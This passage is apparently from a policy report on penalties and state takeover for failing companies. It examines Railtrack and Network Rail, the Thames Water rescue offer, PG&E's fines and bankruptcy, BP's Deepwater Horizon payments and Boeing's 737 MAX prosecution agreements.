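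The Grayrigg derailment happened after Network Rail had brought maintenance in-house. SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment* reports that Network Rail's staff had missed an inspection and that the company did not fully understand how to design, maintain and inspect the part that failed. Network Rail accepted responsibility, and in 2012 a court fined it £4 million. By then the safety record was improving. After Grayrigg, no passenger died in a derailment or collision on the national network until 2020, when a train hit debris from a washed-out drain at Carmont in Scotland.

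It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the takeover. Railtrack itself had started the emergency rail replacement a year before it lost control. The industry was also fitting equipment to stop trains from passing red signals, as regulations had required since 1999. Above all, Network Rail had far more money than Railtrack. A private owner with the same subsidy and a strict regulator might have renewed the track just as quickly.

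The change in maintenance is easier to attribute to the takeover, because Network Rail's directors had no dividends to protect and had taken the job to repair the network. But they decided on the change a year after the administration ended, and a regulator could have ordered Railtrack to employ more engineers or keep a register of its track. Punctuality was also slow to recover, with only 80.5% of trains arriving on time in 2003, compared with about 88% before Hatfield.

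### Thames Water's debts and penalties

Thames Water has around 16 million customers in London and the Thames valley, and about £20 billion of debt. Its failures involve pollution, leaks and poor service more than accidents. In May 2025 Ofwat, the economic regulator for water, fined the company £122.7 million. Of this, £104.5 million was for failings in its sewage operations and £18.2 million for dividends that its performance did not justify. Ofwat later let Thames postpone most of the payment.

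The American investment firm KKR pulled out of a rescue of Thames Water in 2025. Thames's senior lenders then made their own offer through a consortium called London & Valley Water. They proposed to write off part of what Thames owed them and invest new money in return for ownership and more lenient penalties.

The government has wider powers over Thames than it had over Railtrack. A court can put a water company into special administration if the company cannot pay its debts or has breached one of its main duties so seriously that it should not keep its licence. Only ministers or Ofwat can apply. According to PwC's *Water Industry Special Administration Process*, if the court acted because of a breach of duty, the administrator cannot rescue the company by restructuring it and has to transfer the business to a new operator.

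Officials have approved FTI Consulting, an advisory firm, to make contingency plans for a special administration of Thames Water, City AM reported in *Thames Water creditors offer ‘best and final’ rescue funding deal*. The Water (Special Measures) Bill, which the UK Parliament passed in 2025, lets ministers change water companies' licence conditions to recover losses from a special administration. Water customers could therefore pay for the kind of losses that taxpayers bore after Railtrack.

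### The creditors' offer

In spring 2026 Ofwat was planning to accept "undertakings" from Thames in place of fines until 2030, according to City AM's *Thames Water could dodge fines under controversial new Ofwat deal*. If Ofwat found a breach, Thames would spend money fixing it instead of paying the Treasury. Ofwat would also suspend or relax some targets for pollution and leaks. The Environment Agency, a separate regulator, could still bring its own cases. Reuters reported that Ofwat's board was divided over the rescue in *UK's Ofwat board split over approval for Thames Water rescue deal* (2026).

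In June the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, said the offer did not go far enough to protect customers or the environment. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, called nationalisation the best solution for Thames, and in September he announced plans for laws to allow public ownership of failing water companies. A committee of MPs urged the government to drop the creditors' plan, according to LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts due amid rescue*.

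At the start of December, the creditors made what they called their final offer, according to LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*. It included a larger fund for fixing the company's problems, and in return Ofwat would temporarily waive certain performance penalties. The government would also get a "golden share" that let it veto foreign takeovers and major asset sales.

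| | Earlier in 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New equity | £3.35 billion | £3.5 billion |
| New debt | Up to £6.55 billion | More than £6.5 billion |
| Share of existing debt written off | 30% | 40%, or £6.4 billion |
| Fund for fixing problems | £858 million | £1.47 billion |
| Total spending in the regulatory period | £20.4 billion | £21.1 billion |

In early December Ofwat was still reviewing the offer, and Thames was not in special administration. Its lenders had recently agreed to provide another £2.4 billion, enough to keep it running until autumn 2027.

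### Whether to accept

One reason to accept is that fines on Thames no longer reach the people who ran it badly. Its former owners have already written off their investment, so a fine for past spills would take money from repairs or from the new investors. The proposed fund is also 12 times the 2025 fine, so if the money is additional, Ofwat could give up a dozen fines of that size before the public lost out.

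Railtrack's experience supports a deal too. Special administration kept the trains running, but it lasted a year, costs rose, and the government eventually paid for a quick exit. Thames's chairman, Sir Adrian Montague, argues that the creditors offer the fastest route to a turnaround. The creditors might go to court to recover their debt if the state takes control, according to Reuters' *Thames Water creditors propose 'golden share' to avoid nationalization* (2026). The Railtrack shareholders' defeat gives the government only limited reassurance, because lenders generally have stronger claims than shareholders.

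But the creditors are asking for leniency on penalties for Thames's future failures. If Ofwat waives those penalties, the new owners will have less reason to pay to prevent spills, unless the Environment Agency steps in. The fund makes up for this only if its rules direct the money to preventing spills and the money lasts.

Leniency would also be unfair to water companies that borrowed less, because they would still face full penalties while Thames escaped some because its debts left it too weak to pay. Other companies might conclude that heavy borrowing protects them from the regulator. Critics quoted by City AM called the proposal a "regulatory holiday".

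The government also has less reason to give way because a special administrator would keep the water flowing if it refused the creditors' offer. The creditors, however, might then recover less than the 60% they now propose to keep. They improved their terms after Reynolds turned them down and Burnham threatened public ownership, which suggests that the threat of takeover was credible enough to win concessions, including more than £600 million in extra money for repairs.

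A narrower deal would keep most of the benefit. Ofwat could waive penalties only for breaches that Thames cannot fix until a new sewage works or pipe is ready. Each project would have a deadline, and missing several would lead to an application for special administration. Such a deal is easier to supervise at a water company than at a nuclear plant or a railway. Ofwat can count spills and leaks every month and end the waiver if they do not fall, whereas a rail regulator might not discover that an inspection regime was too lax until a train derailed.

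## PG&E: fines, felony convictions and a state takeover held in reserve

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California. One of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010, and its power lines later started a series of deadly wildfires. PG&E has since faced almost every measure short of a takeover, including a record regulatory penalty, criminal convictions, five years of court supervision and bankruptcy. A 2020 law allows a non-profit company to replace PG&E, but California has never used the law.

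### The San Bruno explosion

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. In April 2015 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's utilities and sets their prices, imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E for the explosion. This was the CPUC's largest penalty until May 2020, when it imposed one of about $1.9 billion on PG&E over the wildfires of 2017 and 2018.

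Only $300 million of the $1.6 billion penalty was a fine, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations*. PG&E also had to credit its gas customers $400 million, spend $850 million on pipeline safety, and spend about $50 million on other remedies. A utility normally earns a regulated profit on what it invests in its network. The CPUC denied PG&E that profit on most of the $850 million.

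Two of the CPUC's administrative law judges had proposed a fine of $950 million, KQED reported. Michael Picker, the CPUC's president, raised the total penalty by $200 million but cut the fine, which goes to the state treasury, by $650 million and put the money into safety work. PG&E's customers got safer pipes as a result. Ofwat similarly plans to let Thames Water spend money on repairs instead of paying fines.

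Knickmeyer (2015), in *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion*, reported that Picker doubted financial penalties had much effect on PG&E and called for a review that might lead to its break-up. But this penalty took $1.6 billion from shareholders, as much as PG&E had earned in 2014, and the CPUC had already made them pay $635 million for pipeline work.

### Why the criminal fine was $3 million

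In August 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E on six of 12 counts, five for violating pipeline safety law and one for obstructing the official investigation into the explosion. Prosecutors had first sought $1.13 billion under the Alternative Fines Act, which allows a fine of up to twice what the offender gained or its victims lost. The judge, Thelton Henderson, reduced the maximum to $562 million, twice what PG&E had allegedly gained. Prosecutors then dropped this part of the case without explanation, Courthouse News reported. That left the ordinary limit of $500,000 per count, or $6 million for all 12.

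Henderson imposed the maximum fine of $3 million in January 2017. In 2014, PG&E earned that much about every 16 hours. San Bruno's mayor called the fine "pocket change", according to KQED.

The prosecutors' figures imply that PG&E gained about $281 million from the violations. A $3 million fine could not make the violations unprofitable even if punishment were certain. By Coffee's rule, the CPUC's $1.6 billion penalty could make them unprofitable if PG&E faced at least an 18% chance of punishment. Almost all the deterrence therefore came from the regulator.

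Henderson also sentenced PG&E to five years' probation, the longest term the law allowed. PG&E had to accept an independent monitor of its gas pipelines, have its employees do 10,000 hours of community service, and run television advertisements about its convictions, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2017) also ordered PG&E to commit no further crimes, a standard condition that later extended the case from gas pipelines to wildfires.

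### Falsified pipeline-marking records

A utility has to mark its gas pipes before anyone digs near them, because an excavator that hits an unmarked pipe can cause an explosion. In December 2018 the CPUC opened a case over PG&E's records of this work. CPUC staff had found that PG&E had too few people to mark pipes on time and that it had falsified records between 2012 and 2017 to make late jobs look on time. In 2020 the CPUC set the penalty at $110 million.

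The falsification began after San Bruno and continued through the $1.6 billion penalty and the criminal trial. Those punishments concerned old pipes and poor records of their condition. They did not change the incentives of a supervisor who, much like Coffee's middle manager, had a deadline to meet and too few workers.

### The Camp Fire and 84 manslaughter pleas

In November 2018 a PG&E transmission line started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The court imposed the maximum fine of about $3.5 million, or roughly $42,000 for each death.

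Criminal law usually caps the fine for each count, and legislators set the cap mainly with individuals in mind, for whom prison is the more serious punishment. A company cannot go to prison, which leaves only the fine. Civil liability has no such cap because it rises with the damage. PG&E agreed to pay $13.5 billion to the victims of the Camp Fire and earlier fires, nearly 4,000 times the manslaughter fine.

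Prosecutors can sometimes get more money by settling than by winning a conviction. They charged PG&E over the 2019 Kincade Fire, then dropped the charges in a $55 million settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s utilities commission moves to pass electricity rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026). No one died in that fire, but the settlement was almost 16 times what PG&E paid for 84 manslaughter convictions.

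### What the probation judge could order

One of the conditions added by William Alsup, the federal judge who later supervised the probation, required PG&E to hire and train at least 30 vegetation inspectors of its own. He later regretted not demanding more. PG&E relied on contractors to find and remove dangerous trees, and Alsup thought it did this partly to save on wages and partly so that it could blame the contractors in court. Like Railtrack, PG&E sometimes lacked records of the work and had to ask its contractors for them.

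After the 2017 fires, Alsup also proposed making PG&E turn off lines near uncleared trees before windstorms. PG&E objected strongly, and he urged the company to do this but did not order it. PG&E then adopted shutoffs, and in 2019 its local distribution lines started no fires despite severe windstorms. It relaxed its criteria for shutoffs after customers complained about losing power. In 2020 a tree fell on a live line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people.

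Alsup's account of the 2021 Dixie Fire shows how much PG&E wanted to keep the power on. In July, a tree fell on a remote line and cut off two of its three customers. The third, a railroad, had backup batteries, so PG&E could have switched off the line without inconveniencing anyone. Instead, it left the power on for more than nine hours while a worker tried to reach the fault. The tree slowly heated up and caught fire, starting what became the second-largest wildfire in California's history.

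Alsup had little left to threaten PG&E with because Henderson had already imposed the maximum fine and the maximum term of probation. KQED reported that prosecutors told Alsup in 2019 it was "an open question" whether he could extend the probation beyond five years, while PG&E's lawyers argued that he could not. Prosecutors never asked for an extension, and he declined to order one without their request.

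Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E’s Probation* (2022) that the company would emerge from probation as "a continuing menace to California". While on probation, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires, which killed 113 people and burned 23,956 structures. He suggested splitting it into at least two utilities, with one serving the areas at highest risk of fire. On 31 January 2022, six days after the probation ended, a state agency gave PG&E a safety certificate because the company had met all the statutory requirements, according to the University of San Diego's *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (2022).

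### Bankruptcy and payment in shares

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It had more than $71 billion in assets, but much of that was the pipes and wires it needed to supply customers. California makes a utility pay for all the wildfire damage its equipment causes, even if it acted reasonably, so the claims from the 2017 and 2018 fires were very large.

PG&E settled with insurers for $11 billion and with local governments for $1 billion. It agreed to put $13.5 billion into a trust for roughly 70,000 other victims, half in cash and half in PG&E shares, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *PG&E Fire Victims Will Soon Receive Final Compensation*. Existing shareholders kept their shares, but these now made up a smaller part of the company.

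The trust received about 477.7 million shares in 2020, more than a fifth of the company. It had to sell them at an average of about $14.13 each to raise $6.75 billion. In 2021 the price was near $10, which would have left the trust almost $2 billion short. By 30 June that year it had paid out only $436.4 million, United Policyholders reported. The trust started selling in January 2022 and sold its last shares in December 2023, after the price had recovered. It ended up with just over $14 billion, more than the settlement had promised.

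Even so, the victims did not receive full compensation, mainly because the settlement was too small to cover their claims. The Fire Victim Trust reports that it awarded them $19.57 billion and that its final payment, in October 2026, brought each eligible victim to 71.25% of their award. The table shows how much the share price mattered, excluding the trust's expenses and the money it recovered from PG&E's contractors.

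| Average sale price | Value of shares | Value of trust, with cash | Share of awards it could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.8 billion | $11.5 billion | 59% |
| $14.13 | $6.75 billion | $13.5 billion | 69% |
| $18 | $8.6 billion | $15.3 billion | 78% |

Each $1 change in PG&E's share price changed every victim's compensation by about 2.4 percentage points. The victims therefore had a financial interest in the company's success for more than three years. A large new fine would have lowered the share price and their compensation with it, and another catastrophic fire could have done the same.

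PG&E's payment to victims in shares is the closest real example of Coffee's equity fine, although the shares were compensation and PG&E agreed to issue them. It supports his claim that a company short of cash can pay this way. But Coffee would have given the shares to a public fund, which could wait for a better price more easily than PG&E's victims, many hundreds of whom were still living in travel trailers in January 2022. A state could pay victims in cash at once and keep the shares itself, but taxpayers would then bear the risk of the shares losing value.

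### Six steps towards losing the licence

When the CPUC approved PG&E's bankruptcy plan in May 2020, it added the *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process*, a set of six escalating steps written only for PG&E.

| Step | Main triggers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enhanced reporting | No approved wildfire plan, or too little progress on safety targets | PG&E submits a plan to correct the problem within 20 days |
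| 2. Oversight of management | PG&E fails at Step 1, hides a systemic safety problem, or destroys 1,000 or more buildings, apparently through poor management or rule-breaking | More inspections, spot audits and quarterly appearances before the CPUC |
| 3. Independent monitor | PG&E fails at Step 2 or has no safety certificate | An outside monitor has to approve the plan and oversees the work |
| 4. Chief restructuring officer | PG&E fails at Step 3, commits gross negligence, or destroys 1,000 or more buildings through wilful misconduct or repeated serious violations | An outside executive takes charge of correcting the problem |
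| 5. Receiver | PG&E fails at Step 4 | A court appoints someone to run the company, who may not sell it |
| 6. Licence review | The receiver fails, or a court refuses to appoint one | The CPUC can attach conditions to the licence or revoke it |

PG&E would normally move up one step at a time, though the CPUC can place it directly on a step if the company has met that step's trigger. It leaves a step by completing its plan. A receivership can end once the company has fixed the problem and met its safety targets for 18 months.

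The upper steps are slow to reach. Even if PG&E deliberately burned down a town, the process would start at Step 4, and the CPUC could seek a receiver only after the company failed to carry out another plan. The CPUC also relies on PG&E to report many of the triggers within five business days of a senior manager learning of them. PG&E might not report them, given that it falsified its pipeline-marking records for five years.

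The CPUC has used only Step 1. It placed PG&E there on 15 April 2021 because the company had not given priority to clearing trees around its most dangerous power lines in 2020. In August 2021, a month after the Dixie Fire began, it considered moving PG&E to a higher step but did not. According to the CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E*, the commission removed the company from the process on 1 December 2022 and credited it with better tree clearance.

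### The reserve company

The process had a gap in May 2020, because California law let the CPUC request a receiver only for water and sewer companies. A month later, the California Legislature closed the gap with *The Golden State Energy Act* (2020), which allowed a receiver for PG&E. The law also lets the governor set up Golden State Energy, a non-profit company that could acquire PG&E's network. Customers would eventually elect six of the non-profit's nine directors.

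Golden State Energy could force PG&E to sell only if the CPUC decided that PG&E should lose its licence. Golden State Energy would have to pay PG&E's owners "just compensation", but it could take possession once it had deposited a court's estimate of the amount. It would borrow the money against its own income, and the CPUC would regulate it.

California utilities may not pass fines on to customers, but the Act exempts the new company, Golden State Energy. The exemption is hard to avoid because the company, like a town's water utility, has no shareholders and can charge only its customers.

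### Why California did not take over

Governor Gavin Newsom threatened a state takeover of PG&E in late 2019. That year a group of mayors proposed turning the company into a customer-owned cooperative, and San Francisco offered to buy the grid within the city. Newsom dropped his opposition to PG&E's bankruptcy plan in 2020 after the company agreed to restructure its business and make other safety changes.

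The threat of takeover then became a way to hold PG&E to this agreement. Utility Dive reported that Jerry Hill, the senator who introduced the Act, hoped it would never be needed. PG&E's main union, IBEW 1245 (2020), described the law as a way to keep up pressure on management and said its "most urgent desire" was that the law never take effect.

Price is another obstacle. San Francisco is still trying to buy its local grid from PG&E, and in April 2026 the city valued it at $3.4 billion. PG&E puts the cost at $22.5 billion, including $8.6 billion for separating the grid and for damage to the rest of its business, according to RTTNews' *PG&E Estimates San Francisco Grid Takeover Cost At $22.5 Bln* (2026). Buying the whole company would lead to a similar dispute over a much larger sum.

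A new owner would also take on the fire risk, since it would inherit the same lines, backlog of dangerous trees and duty to pay for damage regardless of fault. Alsup estimated in 2022 that PG&E was at least seven years from catching up on tree clearance. A publicly owned utility might start a catastrophic fire before finishing that work, and it could not raise money by selling shares.

### The wildfire fund

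In 2019 California set up a fund to pay wildfire claims so that another fire would not bankrupt a utility. The three large private utilities had contributed $9.3 billion of shareholders' money by June 2025, and customers pay a surcharge, according to the California Wildfire Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). In 2025 the legislature extended the scheme with another $18 billion, split between customers and shareholders.

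If the CPUC finds that a utility acted imprudently before a fire, the utility's shareholders must repay part of the cost. The law caps their share unless the utility showed conscious or wilful disregard for safety. Investigators blame Southern California Edison's equipment for the Eaton Fire of January 2025, which caused damage estimated in the tens of billions of dollars. Under the cap, the company would pay at most $4.3 billion towards it.

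The fund therefore replaces strict liability with capped liability closer to Shavell's negligence rule. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the yearly chance of a $20 billion fire from 2% to 1%, a benefit to the public of $200 million a year. A utility that skips the measure can expect to lose $86 million a year (2% of $4.3 billion) if the CPUC is sure to find it imprudent after a fire, but only $21.5 million if the CPUC would do so one time in four. The cap weakens the incentive for safety, and a lenient regulator weakens it much more.

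Unlimited liability would give a stronger incentive only to a utility that could pay. PG&E could not, and its victims waited years for partial compensation. The fund at least pays in cash, but it may run out. Taylor reports in *California regulator calls wildfire liability system 'not sustainable' after reform deal fails* that the CPUC expects the fund to fall short of the claims from future fires.

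### Fires since probation

In every year from 2017 to 2021, PG&E's equipment started at least one fire that killed people or cost the company more than $1 billion. Its record since then looks better. By the end of 2025, it had paid $1.29 billion for the Kincade Fire, $1.91 billion for the Dixie Fire and only $107 million for the 2022 Mosquito Fire, according to PG&E's *Wildfire-Related Contingencies*.

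If PG&E still had an even chance of a disastrous fire each year, it would have only about a 6% chance of avoiding one for four years. The risk has probably fallen, but not necessarily because of anything PG&E did. California had an unusually wet winter in 2022–23, and claims for recent fires can take years to arrive. A single windstorm could also reverse the trend. Edison had no record of convictions comparable to PG&E's when the Eaton Fire killed 19 people.

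Some of the improvement may come from equipment settings that PG&E introduced while the Dixie Fire was burning. These cut the power faster when something disturbs a line, and Alsup thought they would have prevented that fire. PG&E had not adopted them earlier despite its fines and convictions, and Alsup asked why it had needed a catastrophe to do so.

PG&E also wants to bury 5,000 miles of power lines over ten years, at a cost of about $16 billion. It says rules the CPUC proposed in 2026 could cut this to 1,100 miles (CBS News, *Proposed SB 884 implementation would reduce undergrounding of powerlines, PG&E says*). The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, argues that insulated overhead lines cost a fifth as much and are faster to install. If so, the same money could protect far more miles of line, though buried lines are safer.

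### The dispute in 2026

In August 2026 Newsom tried to limit what utilities pay after a fire by restricting victims' claims, capping their lawyers' fees and stopping insurers from recovering their losses from the utility, according to Baratta (2026), in *Wildfire Survivors Push Back Against Newsom-Led Utility Bailout*. Fire survivors, insurers and consumer groups opposed the plan. A later version would have let insurers keep their claims, which turned PG&E and Edison against it, and the legislature ended its session without a vote.

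The next day PG&E postponed about $2 billion of the $13.4 billion it had planned to invest in 2027, blaming the cost of borrowing under California's liability law, as KTVU's *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse* reported. The company said it would protect its wildfire work but might delay connecting new homes and data centres. A sole supplier can put pressure on the state this way without losing customers to competitors.

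The CPUC also has to decide who pays the remaining $1.7 billion for the Kincade and Dixie fires. One of its judges proposed charging customers, according to Van Derbeken's *Ratepayers on the hook for $1.7 billion unpaid bill*. The proposal rejects consumer groups' claim that PG&E was negligent, and the CPUC could adopt it in December 2026.

The decision is hard to reconcile with Alsup's view that PG&E could have prevented the Dixie Fire by switching off a line that nobody needed. The CPUC asks whether PG&E acted as a reasonable utility would have, given what it knew at the time. PG&E usually left a line on until someone had found the fault, and Alsup criticized that practice itself. If the CPUC accepts a common industry habit as prudent, shareholders have little reason to pay for anything safer. Edison's investors are watching the decision because the CPUC will have to judge the Eaton Fire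 in a similar proceeding.

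## Large penalties without takeover: BP and Boeing

The US government took over neither BP nor Boeing. Both companies could afford to pay for the harm they caused, unlike PG&E, which went bankrupt over its wildfires. BP paid record penalties for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Boeing paid much smaller fines after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, but regulators grounded the model for 20 months and later limited how many Boeing could build.

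### What BP paid

BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and oil leaked into the sea for 87 days.

BP made its first large commitment before any court had ruled. American law capped an operator's liability for economic damage from a spill at $75 million, unless the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. In June 2010, under pressure from President Obama, BP waived the cap and agreed to pay $20 billion over about three and a half years into a fund for compensation, not fines. It pledged American assets as security and paid no dividends for three quarters.

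In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal counts, including 11 of manslaughter and one of obstructing Congress, and to pay $4 billion. PBS reported that $1.25 billion of this was for criminal fines and $2.4 billion for environmental restoration. BP had five years to pay (BP, 2012).

At the ordinary limit of $500,000 per count, 14 counts would have brought in no more than $7 million. BP's fine was much larger because the company accepted a calculation under the Alternative Fines Act, the law that prosecutors later tried and failed to use against PG&E. Because BP pleaded guilty, prosecutors also did not have to prove its gains or its victims' losses to a jury.

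Prosecutors had less success against individuals. They charged BP's two most senior supervisors on the rig with manslaughter and a former executive with obstruction, according to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*. They later dropped the manslaughter charges. One supervisor received probation for a pollution offence, and prosecutors failed to convict the other or the executive.

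The civil settlement of October 2015 was larger, at $20.8 billion. The breakdown below combines figures from SEJ's *BP Settlement Will Cost $20.8 Billion, Justice Department Says* (2015), Claims Journal's *BP Oil Spill Settlement Finalized, Rises to More Than $20B* (2015) and a Justice Department fact sheet.

| Part of the civil settlement | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Penalties under the Clean Water Act | 5.5 |
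| Damage to natural resources | 8.1 |
| Damage to natural resources that is not yet known | 0.7 |
| Economic losses of the five Gulf states | 4.9 |
| Economic losses of local governments (at most) | 1.0 |
| Cost of assessing the damage | 0.35 |
| Response costs, lost royalties and a false-claims inquiry | 0.25 |
| Total | 20.8 |

Only about a quarter of the money was a penalty. The Clean Water Act sets penalties per barrel, up to $1,100 for an ordinary spill and $4,300 for one caused by gross negligence. Judge Carl Barbier found that BP had been "grossly negligent", as ECO Magazine noted, and that 3.19 million barrels had entered the Gulf. The maximum was therefore $13.7 billion, and BP settled for 40% of it. A per-barrel penalty rises with the harm, so it could reach billions, whereas PG&E's fine for 84 deaths was $3.5 million.

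The settlement also cost BP less than $20.8 billion, because companies could deduct compensation and restoration, though not penalties, from their taxable income. In July 2015, when the settlement stood at $18.7 billion, the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, estimated that BP would pay no more than $14 billion (Democracy Now!, 2015). That is about what BP would pay if it deducted everything except the $5.5 billion penalty at the 35% tax rate of the time. The same calculation for the final settlement gives a cost of $15.4 billion, with taxpayers in effect covering the other $5.4 billion. The Justice Department could have prevented this by making BP agree not to claim the deduction.

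The government also used its position as a customer. In November 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts, citing the company's lack of "business integrity". BP could not win new leases to drill in the Gulf, but it could continue its existing contracts, so the suspension did not interrupt the large supply of fuel it sold to the US military. Unlike a fine, the suspension cost BP more the longer the company took to satisfy officials. The agency lifted it in March 2014 in return for five years of independent auditing.

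Claims Journal reported that by October 2015 BP had set aside $53.7 billion for the disaster. It raised much of the money by selling oilfields and refineries. *Paying the Price for Environmental Disaster* notes that BP had paid over $25 billion in less than five years, whereas the litigation over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill took 20 years. BP's victims also did much better than PG&E's, who waited years for 71% of what they were owed.

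These payments came too late to show whether penalties had made BP careful before 2010, but BP had already paid smaller penalties. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, BP pleaded guilty to a felony and paid a $50 million fine, about a day's profit for a company that often earned more than $15 billion a year. In 2009 workplace-safety officials proposed a further $87 million in fines because BP had not fixed hazards at the refinery as it had promised. BP has had no disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon since, but it had none before 2010 either, so this is weak evidence that the larger penalties worked.

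### Robert Reich's receivership proposal

On 31 May 2010, the former US labour secretary Robert Reich proposed that the government put BP into temporary receivership and take over its operations in the Gulf until the well stopped leaking (Reich, 2010). In a Marketplace broadcast two days later, he limited the proposal to BP's North American subsidiary (*Time to put BP into temp. receivership*, 2010).

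His first reason, in Truthdig's *Five Reasons Obama Should Take Over BP*, was that BP was not telling the truth about the size of the leak. He was right, as BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress through false statements about how fast the oil was flowing, and it paid securities regulators another $525 million over the same issue. He also told Democracy Now! that the company whose recklessness had apparently caused the spill should not be directly in charge of stopping it.

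The Obama administration answered that BP had the equipment and expertise. Closing a well under 1,500 metres of water takes drilling ships, remote-controlled submarines and engineers who know the well, and the government had almost none of these. The World's *Should the government takeover BP?* (2013) recounts that Reich accepted this but thought a receiver could give orders to BP's own engineers. Those engineers would have stayed in their jobs, so the government's lack of equipment and expertise did not rule out a takeover.

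A better objection is that a receiver has to know which orders to give. If BP's engineers proposed pumping heavy mud into the well and warned that the well might rupture, a receiver without independent experts could only accept their advice or guess. A government with such experts may not need receivership. Federal officials already had the legal power to direct the response to a spill. By the summer, government scientists were reviewing BP's plans, and BP needed approval for each major step. BP's engineers capped the well on 15 July and finished sealing it in September.

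Reich (2010) made a weak legal argument for taking over BP. He suggested that the White House could simply say that a 1990 pollution law gave it the authority. He compared BP with the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors, which the government had recently taken over. But those companies had to accept the government's terms because they needed public money, whereas BP had plenty of its own. BP's shareholders would have sued, perhaps while the oil was still flowing.

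The political scientist Theda Skocpol, whom Reich quoted at length in *Take charge of Gulf oil spill?*, objected to a takeover on political grounds. She thought nobody could fix the leak for many months, so a president who took control would be blamed for BP's failure. A government facing this risk may avoid a takeover even when it would help. The objection is weaker if BP was hiding information, because that would harm the public no matter who was blamed.

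### What Boeing concealed

Boeing sold the 737 MAX as an updated 737 that pilots could fly with little extra training. Its larger engines changed how it handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing first intended MCAS to work only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but then extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off.

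A group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided how much training pilots needed. Two of Boeing's technical pilots learned of the extension of MCAS in 2016 but did not tell the group, so the FAA left MCAS out of its training report. Prosecutors alleged that airlines' manuals and training materials also omitted MCAS, and that Boeing kept concealing information from the FAA after the aircraft entered service, according to JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy* (2021).

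In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the MCAS software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The pilots did not know the software existed. In March 2019 the same failure occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, whose pilots knew about MCAS but could not regain control, as Fortune (2024) reported. All 157 people on board died.

### Three agreements with prosecutors

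In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a deferred prosecution agreement with it the same day. Of the $2.5 billion they announced, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for victims' families, according to DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021). The fine was $243.6 million. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor because they attributed the concealment to specific individuals rather than the whole company, PubKGroup reported. They later tried one of the two technical pilots for fraud, and a jury acquitted him.

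On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines. The panel, called a "door plug", fills an unused exit, and workers had left out the four bolts that should have held it in place. Nobody died. In May the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, so the missing bolts were not themselves the breach.

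Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because it gave the court too little say over the monitor and because it required diversity to be considered in choosing one. In May 2025, prosecutors proposed a non-prosecution agreement, under which they would drop the charge. They argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment.

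| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | No | Yes | No |
| New fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| New money for families | $500 million | For the court to decide | $444.5 million |
| Spending on safety and compliance | No fixed sum | $455 million | $455 million |
| Outside oversight | None | Independent monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing |

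O'Connor had rejected a deal that included a conviction and a monitor, and the 2025 agreement that followed included neither. He warned that the new agreement would not ensure public safety but concluded that he had no power to block it, according to ArcaMax. He dismissed the charge in November 2025.

Thirty-one families appealed. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had already ended that agreement. It also found that prosecutors had consulted the families about the 2025 agreement in a video call, and that it had no jurisdiction to review whether dismissing the charge served the public interest. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime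 Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had called the challenge "premature" in 2023 and now said it came too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case, according to Curley (2026), *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

The fines look small by Coffee's rule. Prosecutors calculated that Boeing had saved $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training for pilots, and the 2021 fine was the same amount. That fine could deter a similar concealment only if punishment were certain. The two fines together are twice the gain, which is enough if the chance of punishment is at least 50%. Twice the gain is also the limit under the Alternative Fines Act, so even the maximum fine is enough only if the state catches at least half of all offenders.

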